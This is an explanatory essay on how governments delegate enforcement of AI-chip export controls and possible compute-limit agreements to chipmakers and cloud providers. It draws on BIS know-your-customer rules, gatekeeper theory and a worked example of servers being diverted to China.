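# Chipmakers and cloud providers as delegated enforcers of national AI commitments

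## Chipmakers, cloud providers and the promises states make about AI

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, answered questions from the US Senate Banking Committee about the smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could hold the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had already told the senators in writing that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His statement does not settle how far a government can rely on a seller to police its own sales.

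Governments have begun to make pledges about who may use advanced AI computing, where, and for what. A pledge may be a declared policy, an assurance to another state or a treaty. Governments own few of the chips, however. Private companies design and sell them, install them in data centres and rent them out, so governments have to keep their pledges largely through those companies. In delegated enforcement, a state relies on a private firm to apply a public rule to the firm's own customers. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD vet their buyers. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google vet the customers who rent their computing power and sometimes restrict what they do with it. Each firm is an intermediary between the state that makes a rule and the party the state wants to restrain. Other governments mostly cannot see inside these firms, but they have to decide how much a firm's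 compliance should count as evidence that its government is keeping a pledge.

### From designer to cloud customer

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia and AMD design such chips but own no factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the advanced ones, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Server builders then install the chips in computers, with eight to a machine in one common design and 72 to a rack in a larger one.

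Nvidia's chips then reach end customers through three sales channels, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and others buy through distributors and resellers. The big distributors, such as Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, are few in number and seldom deal with the end customer. They sell instead to a great many resellers, most of them small, around the world.

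The servers end up in a data centre, whose operator may use them itself or rent them out. A cloud customer, which may well be in another country, opens an account, uploads its data and programs, and pays for the hours it uses. Using chips over a network without owning or holding them is called remote access.

Few firms hold the main positions because each is very expensive to enter. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and money alone does not buy the manufacturing experience needed to run it. A rival chip designer has to persuade programmers to leave software they have spent years building around Nvidia's products. A large cloud provider has to pay for data centres, power and chips long before customers' payments come in, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than half of the world market. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and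 Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, repeats a well-known explanation of why computing power interests regulators: as a physical resource in a concentrated supply chain, it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Algorithms do not have these properties once they have been copied.

A rule for chip designers has to reach only a handful of companies, but a rule for resellers has to reach many small firms in many jurisdictions, some of which may exist only to make one purchase. Scott's complaint at the hearing was partly about such "third country intermediaries". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang accepted that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them, but maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules. Both can be true, because a chip may change hands several times after Nvidia sells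 it.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Sellers also need specific permission to ship controlled goods to organisations on BIS's Entity List. The regulations extend to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country, so a reseller in Singapore can break American law without dealing with an American. BIS can impose civil penalties on such a firm by itself, but a criminal case needs the Justice Department, an indictment and usually an extradition.

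Much of the information in this system comes from the seller. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically, and BIS can check them against the licence, the invoices and the carrier's records. Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. They describe an agency with a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the 2027 fiscal year would be enough. They conclude that the most workable checks for now rely on private companies for much of the work. They favour strong export controls, so this reads more as a concession to circumstances than as enthusiasm for self-policing.

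### Three kinds of pledge

The American limits on chips for China are the leading example of a declared national policy. The government has announced that it will keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers, and it enforces the policy through BIS licences. Which chips it restricts has changed. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the administration has loosened some controls, letting Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China, while trying to stop Nvidia's more powerful B200 chips from getting there through third countries. In May 2026 it licensed sales of the older H200. These sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China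 Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Congress may change the rules again. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would require location tracking on advanced chips and require exporters to tell the government when a product has gone astray. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0 in March. In September, Senate Republicans agreed to attach Cotton's bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which was then delayed until after the elections. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Google lobbied against the bill, arguing that even the impression of deeper government control would make foreign customers distrust American products.

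A government that sets a policy alone can relax it alone, and a firm that then sells H200s under licence complies fully with a weaker pledge. Outside observers can use the firm's record to check whether it followed the rule in force at the time, but not whether that rule still matches what the government first announced.

A government that wants chips may give an assurance to the government that controls their supply, which then relies on it. The United Arab Emirates gave one in May 2025, when it agreed with Washington on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House announced that the Emirates had committed to bring their national-security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology against diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, user or use that the rules forbid. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates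 and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, on condition that the companies meet security and reporting requirements. So one government gives the assurance to another, but much of the work of keeping it falls to a company that receives the chips and has close ties to its own state.

Malaysia's case is looser. In July 2025, while Washington was considering limits on chip sales to the country, the Malaysian trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Malaysia did this more to keep its access to chips than as its half of a signed bargain. The rule also applies only to chips that are moved, so it does not cover remote use of chips inside Malaysia. Scott's opening statement at the December hearing named Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as places where Chinese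 developers reportedly use American chips by remote access.

BIS offers individual companies a similar exchange. It can approve a data-centre operator in advance as a Validated End User, so that the operator's suppliers don't need to seek a licence for each shipment. In return, as Avellar and Grunewald note, the operator must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

**An agreement to limit AI development.** This remains a proposal. Most versions that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate any AI model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, with others at 10²³ and 10²⁴. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add one above which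 nobody could. Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose a treaty with a compute threshold, audits above it, and a network of national AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development.

The exponents hide how much these numbers differ in practice. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in real training. At that rate:

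- one chip reaches 10²¹ FLOP in about 29 days
- 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 29 days

The lowest threshold would require a cloud provider to watch almost any customer who rents a single chip for a month, while the highest would cover a much smaller number of very large accounts. The thresholds would need regular revision because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. One proposal would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

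No binding international agreement of this kind exists as of early December 2026. The closest is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not cap AI development. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to draw up within a year a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

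The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are still at the talking stage. At a Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, counts this among the useful steps at a meeting without major breakthroughs. According to BigGo Finance, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen. They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology at the same gathering. A verified ceiling on training seems unlikely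 to come out of these talks soon.

The companies have taken small steps in the meantime. In September, Trump gathered American technology executives to sign an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits to what their models can do. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) welcomes the idea but thinks it will fail without a global agreement. Fauchet also asks whether the companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance.

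### The Paris Call

States and companies have at least signed the same declaration. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The wording was also still changing. The Canadian version refers to urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

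The signatories promise common methods for evaluating advanced models, compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down their models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion.

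For delegated enforcement, it is more telling that no chipmaker signed the declaration. Microsoft is the only major cloud provider on either list, and the specific duties in the text apply to it as a model developer, since none concerns selling chips or renting out computing power. The declaration includes a general principle that every actor in the AI "ecosystem" should be accountable according to its role, but it does not define the role of a chip seller or data-centre owner.

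### Three delegated tasks

Governments give firms three jobs. The first is applying export rules, which means working out whether a sale needs a licence, applying for one if it does, and refusing the order if BIS denies it. This job falls to chipmakers, server builders, distributors and resellers. The second is customer screening, or "know your customer", which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. Sellers and cloud providers can both do this, but a seller does it around the time of a sale, while a cloud provider has a continuing relationship with the customer. The third is limiting use, where a cloud provider restricts what a customer may do with rented computing power or how much of it one customer may have.

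American policy on China relies mostly on the first two. An agreement to limit AI development would rely heavily on the third, because the operator of a data centre is usually the only party besides the customer with a direct record of how many chips a job used and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald expect that checks built for export control could later serve such an agreement. But they wrote in September 2026 that the Export Administration Regulations did not yet regulate cloud access. A Chinese developer who rents time on an advanced chip in Malaysia may therefore break no export rule, while anyone who shipped that developer the same chip would need a licence.

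## What it means for a state to delegate enforcement to a firm

A server builder that turns away a buyer because BIS would not license the sale does some of BIS's work. Delegated enforcement requires a public rule, a firm that can withhold something its customer needs, and a customer whose conduct the state is trying to control. Several other arrangements lack one of these but look much the same to a foreign government, which will misjudge how well a pledge is being kept if it confuses them with delegated enforcement.

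### Self-regulation, compliance and auditing

A cloud provider may forbid some kinds of AI training in its terms of service and close the accounts of customers who ignore the ban. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call this self-regulation and welcome it. The firm enforces its own rule rather than the state's. Customers may not notice the difference, since the account closes either way. But the provider can drop the term without anyone's approval, so its government cannot promise other governments that the term will stay.

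In ordinary compliance, a firm restrains only itself, as when a factory stays within its emissions limit. Export controls look like ordinary compliance because the seller must get the licence, but the government is using the seller to restrict buyers. The US government wants to keep Nvidia's B200 chips from Chinese buyers, and it can reach Nvidia much more easily than it can reach them.

Claussen's *Trade Agencies’ New Corporate Governance Toolkit* describes a wider shift of this sort in American trade policy. Governments used to agree on standards with each other and then enforce them on their own companies. American officials now often skip the agreement and act directly on companies, both at home and abroad. Claussen counts the October 2022 chip export rules as an example.

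An auditor reports on a firm but usually cannot stop it. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law review article on large companies that American agencies require to police other businesses, gives the example of Facebook. A 2012 Federal Trade Commission order required Facebook to hire an outside auditor. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign the reports, and Facebook could have responded by hiring a different auditor. An auditor has more power where the law requires its signature before the firm can proceed.

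Some rules only require firms to report. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) examines a proposal that borrows from anti-money-laundering rules and would make firms tell regulators when they suspect a client of wrongdoing. A firm that has reported has done its duty, and the state must still stop the wrongdoing itself. The Biden administration's plans for cloud providers mostly worked this way. As Heim and colleagues explain, providers would have had to identify foreign customers and report very large training runs, but no authority explicitly required them to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later prove dangerous. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

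### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The standard legal account of firms in this position is Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), which asks when the law should punish people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. *Gatekeepers* defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation.

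Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for compelling a third party to do this. In plainer words:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty the state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
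4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Chip smuggling clearly meets the condition that violators are hard to deter directly. A shell company set up for one purchase has little to lose from a fine, and its owners may live beyond the reach of American courts. A cap on AI training is a weaker case because its main targets would be a small number of large developers with offices, bank accounts and shareholders. A government could punish these developers directly and would need cloud providers mostly to find out what they were doing.

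Chipmakers and cloud providers already check their customers, but largely to find out whether they will pay, and a smuggler with cash passes that check. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) notes that gatekeepers usually gain nothing from the misconduct they could prevent. A chip seller fits this theory badly because it collects the full price of a server whether the server stays in Malaysia or ends up in Shenzhen. A later section discusses what might outweigh this incentive to sell.

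Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. Nvidia's refusal hurts a buyer because few companies sell anything comparable, but a small reseller's refusal delays the same buyer by perhaps a few days, until another reseller agrees to sell. Cloud providers are somewhere in between. A developer that one provider turns away can go to a smaller one, use one in a country without the rule, or split the job among several. Heim and colleagues raise these concerns and argue that oversight of cloud computing will work only if many countries adopt it. A firm's reliability as a gatekeeper therefore depends on how many of its competitors the rule also covers.

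A cloud provider is better at detecting violations than a chipmaker because it already records each customer's usage for billing. A chipmaker can check its direct buyer fairly cheaply, but learning about a buyer three resales away may require an investigator on site.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent parties. For example, a university in Kuala Lumpur may wait weeks for servers because its order resembles a smuggler's. Heim and colleagues would limit this harm by checking only customers who use enough computing power to build the most advanced models. They report that critics of a broader American proposal to verify every foreign cloud customer called it intrusive, ineffective against cyber threats and bad for American providers' competitiveness.

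Kraakman distinguished several roles as well, which Zittrain summarises. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. Checking a buyer's name against the Entity List is a bouncer's job, and most of what a chipmaker does is close to it. A cloud provider can do the same when a customer opens an account, and can then act as a chaperone for as long as the customer stays. (Zittrain lists whistleblowers among the gatekeepers, whereas *The New Gatekeepers* reads Kraakman as contrasting the two. Kraakman's own definition, which turns on the power to disrupt, favours the second reading.)

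Customers also depend more on chip firms than on the accountants Kraakman had in mind. An accountant's client can switch to a rival. According to *The New Gatekeepers*, large firms that police their suppliers and contractors are in a much stronger position, because they are the client, and losing their business can ruin the other side. Nvidia, like an accountant, is paid by the companies it has to vet, but many of them cannot easily do without its chips. That probably makes it a stronger gatekeeper than an accounting firm while good chips are scarce, and a weaker one if they become plentiful.

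### Regulator, intermediary and target

Kraakman's theory covers one firm facing one wrongdoer. For longer chains, political scientists use a more general model. Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, which they wrote with Duncan Snidal, start from the usual picture of regulation, in which a regulator (R) makes rules for a target (T). They add an intermediary (I) between the two:

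R → I → T

An intermediary is any party that acts with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behaviour. It can be an auditor, a certification company, a campaigning group or another state. It doesn't need to have the power to stop anything or to be legally liable, so delegated enforcement is only a small part of what the model covers. Targets and intermediaries also tell the regulator what is wrong with its rules.

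For a direct chip sale, the regulator is BIS, the intermediary is Nvidia, and the target is the buyer. For a limit on AI training, the regulator would be a national authority, the intermediary a cloud provider, and the target a developer. Abbott and Levi-Faur also allow for chains of intermediaries, which are needed to describe chip sales through distributors and resellers. Each company in the chain is subject to BIS's rule and must apply it to the next company.

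When a state makes an international pledge, it becomes an intermediary as well as the firm. If the United States promised other countries that no American data centre would train a model above some limit, those countries would rely on the American government to keep the promise and on cloud providers to enforce the limit, but they would deal only with the government.

Regulators turn to intermediaries, in this account, for their operational capacity, expertise, independence or legitimacy. Chip and cloud firms have plenty of capacity and expertise, because they deal with the customers every day and understand the hardware. They are much less independent, because the customers pay them. Abbott and Levi-Faur warn that a target who pays the intermediary, and can choose which one to use, may shop around for a lenient one, as a smuggler does by trying one reseller after another. Their legitimacy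 is also doubtful, at least abroad, where a customer who distrusts the US government is unlikely to trust an American company that checks up on it for that government.

The same paper discusses capture, in which one party dominates another and keeps it from doing its regulatory job. In the familiar kind, an industry dominates its regulator. An intermediary can do this too, because it often knows more than the regulator about how the rules work in practice. Nvidia knows more than BIS about what its chips can do, and it has a large interest in where BIS sets its limits. In the less familiar reverse case, a regulator may bring in an intermediary to create an illusion of action. A government that did not much want to keep a pledge could hand it to firms that had no means of carrying it out, then point to the firms' paperwork as evidence that it had acted.

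### What a chipmaker gives up at the sale

Heim and colleagues assign four roles to what they call compute providers, a group that includes cloud companies and firms, such as Meta, that run large data centres mainly for themselves. As securers, providers protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information on who used which machines and for how long, which can help investigators after an incident. As verifiers, they check whether customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they said they would do. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off access to computing power.

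Heim and colleagues distinguish verification from enforcement because a provider may do one without the other. It may have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence, without having found anything itself, or it may find a violation, report it, and leave the response to the government.

According to a 2024 assessment, cloud providers had developed these capacities very unevenly. They already kept extensive records and routinely closed accounts. They could probably recognise a very large training job and estimate its size, as a later section explains. But they could not check which data a customer was training on, or block a particular model, without looking at the customer's code or data, which they generally promise not to do. Their security was good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against well-funded experts.

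A chipmaker loses most of this once the buyer takes delivery.

| Capacity | Cloud provider, during a rental | Chipmaker, after a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Guards the site, updates the hardware and keeps customers' data apart | Can publish security updates for the owner to install |
| Record keeping | Logs which machines each customer uses, and when | Knows what it sold and to whom, but not who has it now |
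| Verification | Can check the customer's identity and, for very large jobs, the type of work | Can ask questions, which the owner may ignore |
| Enforcement | Can slow or stop a job, or close the account | Can refuse the next order or withhold support |

Of a chipmaker's means of enforcement, record keeping remains the most useful after a sale. Investigators who find a smuggled server can use the sales records to decide where to start asking questions. The threat to refuse the next order has some force against a data-centre company that plans to buy chips every year, but none against a shell company that never meant to order again. For this reason, Heim and colleagues regard cloud computing as a more precise and adaptable tool than hardware controls.

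### The case for delegating

Supporters of delegation point out that each large cloud provider serves many AI developers, so a government can reach them all through a few companies. Heim and colleagues note that far fewer companies can host the most advanced AI work than there are banks, which already keep records for governments and verify their customers. Airlines also have to check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. *The New Gatekeepers* adds that agencies already supervise most of the big firms, which makes it easier to give those firms another duty than to license and oversee a new profession of inspectors. American agencies have delegated enforcement in several industries, requiring BP, for example, to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms and American Express to monitor independent debt collectors.

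Firms already hold the usage records a government would want. In the scheme Heim and colleagues sketch, a developer tells its provider what it intends to run, and the provider compares this with what the machines actually do. The provider reports to the government only if the two don't match, so the government need not collect data on everyone else.

Speed matters most for usage limits. A training run can finish in a few months and a prosecution may take years, but a provider can suspend an account the day it finds a violation. Similarly, a chip seller can refuse a sale before the chips ship, which is much easier than recovering a server from another country.

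Delegation also saves the state money, which may be the deciding factor for an agency as short of funds as BIS. The companies hire the screening staff, pay for the software, and pass at least part of the bill on to customers. *The New Gatekeepers* calls this kind of enforcement promising for "resource-strapped regulators". But the state still has to check the firms, which reduces the saving. Heim and colleagues expect that governments would need more staff for spot checks and investigations, and perhaps a licensing system for the providers.

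The main objection in this literature is that delegation weakens accountability. A customer turned down by a cloud provider may get a form email instead of dealing with a public agency such as BIS. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that a badly designed scheme would create broad, unaccountable authority, with little public consultation and little chance of court review, and it declines to endorse the practice while it is so new. Heim and colleagues propose adding an appeals process.

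Private enforcement may also be poorly suited to security. In *Effectuating Public International Law Through Market Mechanisms?*, van Aaken (2008) argues that businesses can help make international law effective where the market gives them a reason to, such as when breaking a rule makes their transactions more expensive. But she does not expect this to work in every field, and the exception she names is security. Her doubt applies fairly strongly to chips, because the market does not penalize selling a server to a smuggler until a government creates a penalty. Delegation therefore saves the state some work, but the state must still supply the threat of punishment.

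### Cases at the edge of the definition

Google rents out computing power and also owns Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories. In October 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that DeepMind's most advanced research has first claim on the company's computing capacity, even though this can limit cloud sales (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). Lokenauth's blog post *Google Earning Report* cites the finance chief's estimate that just over half of Google's machine-learning computing in 2026 would go to cloud customers and the rest to internal uses. If that is right, Google is very probably the largest user of its own machine-learning computing.

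Google enforces a public limit on somebody else when it applies the limit to a start-up on its cloud, but applying the same limit to DeepMind is ordinary compliance, because Google is restraining only itself. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by not classing itself as a customer, and they are right that the limit should cover DeepMind. But the law would then be regulating Google as a developer, so an outside government should not treat Google's report on DeepMind as coming from an intermediary.

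Part-ownership is harder to classify. Google may buy $10 billion of shares in Anthropic, an AI developer that uses Google's AI chips, called TPUs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use*, 2026). Google also sells complete TPU systems to customers (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026), so it can be a customer's chipmaker, cloud provider, shareholder and competitor at once. Anthropic is still a separate company that Google could refuse to serve, so this counts as a weak form of delegation. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for such partners to collude on false reports, because both gain from fast progress in AI. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and, in some cases, limits on the partnerships.

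A firm that refuses customers without any legal duty to do so is regulating itself, even if the government welcomes the result. Such policies can change quickly. Heim and colleagues recall that Microsoft proposed in 2017 that big technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland" and take no government's side in cyberattacks. Five years later it was helping to defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. No legislature voted on either position, though many people would approve of both.

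A refusal that follows a quiet request from officials is harder to classify. The state is relying on the firm, and Abbott and Levi-Faur's model allows for such informal arrangements. But without a public rule, outsiders cannot tell what the firm agreed to do or whether it did it. When judging a pledge, it seems safer to class such a refusal as self-regulation until the government puts the request in writing.

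A chipmaker that lets customers decline its tracking software is not yet a delegated enforcer. In 2006 Zittrain predicted that regulators who lost control over computer networks would turn to software makers and ask them to write programs that the makers could recall or alter after users had them. Tracking software would similarly give a chipmaker back a little of the control it loses when it sells a chip. But smugglers will decline optional tracking, and Kraakman's condition was that a gatekeeper should work whatever the wrongdoer prefers. Optional tracking is a service to honest customers, who may well want to prove where their chips are. It would become delegated enforcement if a government barred the chipmaker from selling to anyone who refused the software.

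## What export rules require a chip seller to know about its buyers

An American chip seller has to get a licence when a sale needs one, and it has to stop when it knows that somebody is about to break the rules. It does not have to guarantee that its chips stay where it sends them. Many arguments about smuggling depend on the word "knows", which has a broader meaning in export law than in ordinary speech.

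### When a sale needs a licence

The seller first checks whether the chip is controlled. BIS controls processors above certain performance levels and the servers built around them; these controls don't cover ordinary laptop chips. The seller then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and according to its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), sellers need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. China is in D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo. The Biden administration had planned a much wider licensing system, but BIS dropped the plan in May 2025. The law firm Miller & Chevalier expected its replacement to ease sales to some key markets while cracking down on diversion to China.

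A sale can require a licence because of who owns the buyer, even when the destination alone would not require one. For example, a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, and BIS's default is to refuse it. BIS may also require a licence because of the chips' intended use, if the seller knows that a cloud provider anywhere will use them to train an AI model for a Chinese-headquartered company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

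A seller can determine a chip's performance from its own data sheet and the destination from the shipping address. It relies heavily on what the buyer says to learn who owns the buyer and how the chips will be used.

Some violations don't require knowledge. BIS's *Part 764*, the chapter on enforcement, contains a basic ban on prohibited exports with no knowledge requirement, so a company that ships to Shenzhen without the necessary licence can't use ignorance as a defence. A separate ban covers anyone who sells, transports, finances or services an item knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. This second ban can apply to a seller several steps away from the smuggler. Criminal penalties, which can reach 20 years in prison for an individual, apply only to willful violations.

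### Knowledge, red flags and self-blinding

Under BIS's definition, a person has knowledge of a fact if they are certain of it or are aware of "a high probability" that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness if the person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A salesman who is sure that a reseller will send servers to Shenzhen therefore has knowledge, as does one who thinks it very likely. One who has taken care not to find out may have it too. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog, dates this wording to 1996 and says the American law against foreign bribery has used the same test since 1988. In bribery cases, the test helps prosecutors reach companies whose agents pay the bribes for them.

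A seller that is careless but honest probably does not meet the definition of knowledge. BIS (2004) proposed a stricter test based on what a reasonable person would have concluded, with a safe harbour for firms that followed set precautions, but the older wording is still in force.

The seller's knowledge also has to concern a particular violation. Huang's general belief that smugglers are moving Nvidia's chips does not make the company's next sale to Dell illegal. That belief would matter much more if Nvidia had reason to connect the smuggling with a particular buyer.

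Sellers rarely have certainty about a buyer, so BIS gives them a procedure for suspicion. It is set out in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the agency's "Know Your Customer" guidance:

1. The seller looks for red flags in the information that reaches it. If it finds none, it may generally take the customer's word and has no duty to verify it.
2. If it finds one, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination.
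3. It then reconsiders everything it knows in light of the answers. A satisfactory explanation lets the sale go ahead.
4. If it is still worried, it should refuse the sale or send the information to BIS and wait.

If a seller goes ahead without an explanation for a red flag, BIS may later treat it as having known. The older red flags apply to any trade. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, or a customer who offers cash for something buyers usually finance, turns down routine installation, or names a freight company as the final destination.

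In May 2025 BIS added eleven more red flags for AI chips. One applies to any customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another applies to a customer that did receive them and whose orders then rose significantly. Together these two must cover nearly every company that has grown during the AI boom, so at a chip company a red flag can be little more than a routine prompt to ask questions. Some of the others are stronger warnings, such as a buyer whose data centre operator cannot confirm that the site has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers, or a buyer whose address is a law office.

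The same guidance recommends that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and get a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. It advises extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. Ten megawatts can power roughly 7,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. BIS also calls visiting sites or using outside auditors a best practice.

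Most of this is advice. BIS warns at the start of its general guidance that the guidance "does not change or interpret" the regulations, and a seller does not break a rule merely by skipping a site visit. The visit matters because a company that ignored obvious signs will find it harder to argue later that it didn't know.

A firm may not avoid knowledge by cutting off information that would normally reach it, for instance by having its sales staff discourage customers from mentioning where the goods are going. BIS calls this self-blinding and would usually treat such a policy as grounds for a heavier penalty. It can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole firm. If an Nvidia sales manager in Taipei hears over dinner that a customer's servers are bound for Shenzhen, BIS may treat Nvidia as knowing this even if nobody at headquarters has been told.

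But the warning is about closing channels that already exist. A seller that sees no red flags has no general duty to open new ones. A chipmaker that could collect location data from its chips but lets customers decline is probably not blinding itself, as long as such data is an optional extra. The argument that it is blinding itself would be stronger if most customers routinely shared their locations and the chipmaker chose not to look.

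### One batch of servers and five transfers

Suppose Nvidia sells 800 chips to a server builder in California, which installs them in 100 servers. The builder sells the servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a reseller in Malaysia, which sells them to a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur. None of the companies has a Chinese parent. Under the country groups BIS was using in May 2025, none of these sales needs a licence. Six months later the data centre ships the servers to Shenzhen without applying for one.

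| Transfer | Status under the export rules | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker to server builder | Domestic sale | The chipmaker, if it knows a violation is coming |
| Server builder to distributor | Export to Singapore | The builder, for its export filings, and for the later smuggling if it knows |
| Distributor to reseller | Re-export to Malaysia | The distributor, if it knows |
| Reseller to data centre | Transfer within Malaysia | The reseller, if it knows |
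| Data centre to Shenzhen | Re-export without a licence | The data centre, plus any shipper or earlier seller that knew |

If the data centre had had a Chinese parent all along, the reseller would have broken the rules by supplying it without a licence. Nvidia would still be liable only if it knew. If the distributor had told Nvidia's account manager that the servers would go on to China, Nvidia could not lawfully have sold the chips, even though its own sale took place within California.

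Avellar and Grunewald also say that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They don't think it feasible to trace every chip through the whole supply chain, since that would mean getting records from many small companies in several countries. In their view, document checks are mostly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. Even those checks would mainly stop unsophisticated offenders, because documents can be forged.

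The chipmaker still has a few duties after the sale. It may not service a server it knows was smuggled, and BIS treats a repair request for a machine with a doubtful licence history as a red flag. BIS also considers any statement the company has made to it, for example in a licence application, to remain in effect, and the company must correct the statement in writing as soon as it learns that an important fact has changed.

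In the example, though, Nvidia needed no licence and may have told BIS nothing about Kuala Lumpur, so it has little to correct. It also has no general duty to report other people's violations. Under *Part 764*, someone who learns of a violation "may notify" the agency. Nvidia could find out that the servers were in Shenzhen, refuse to repair them, and in most circumstances not tell BIS. Cotton's bill, the Chip Security Act, would create a duty to report chips that have been diverted.

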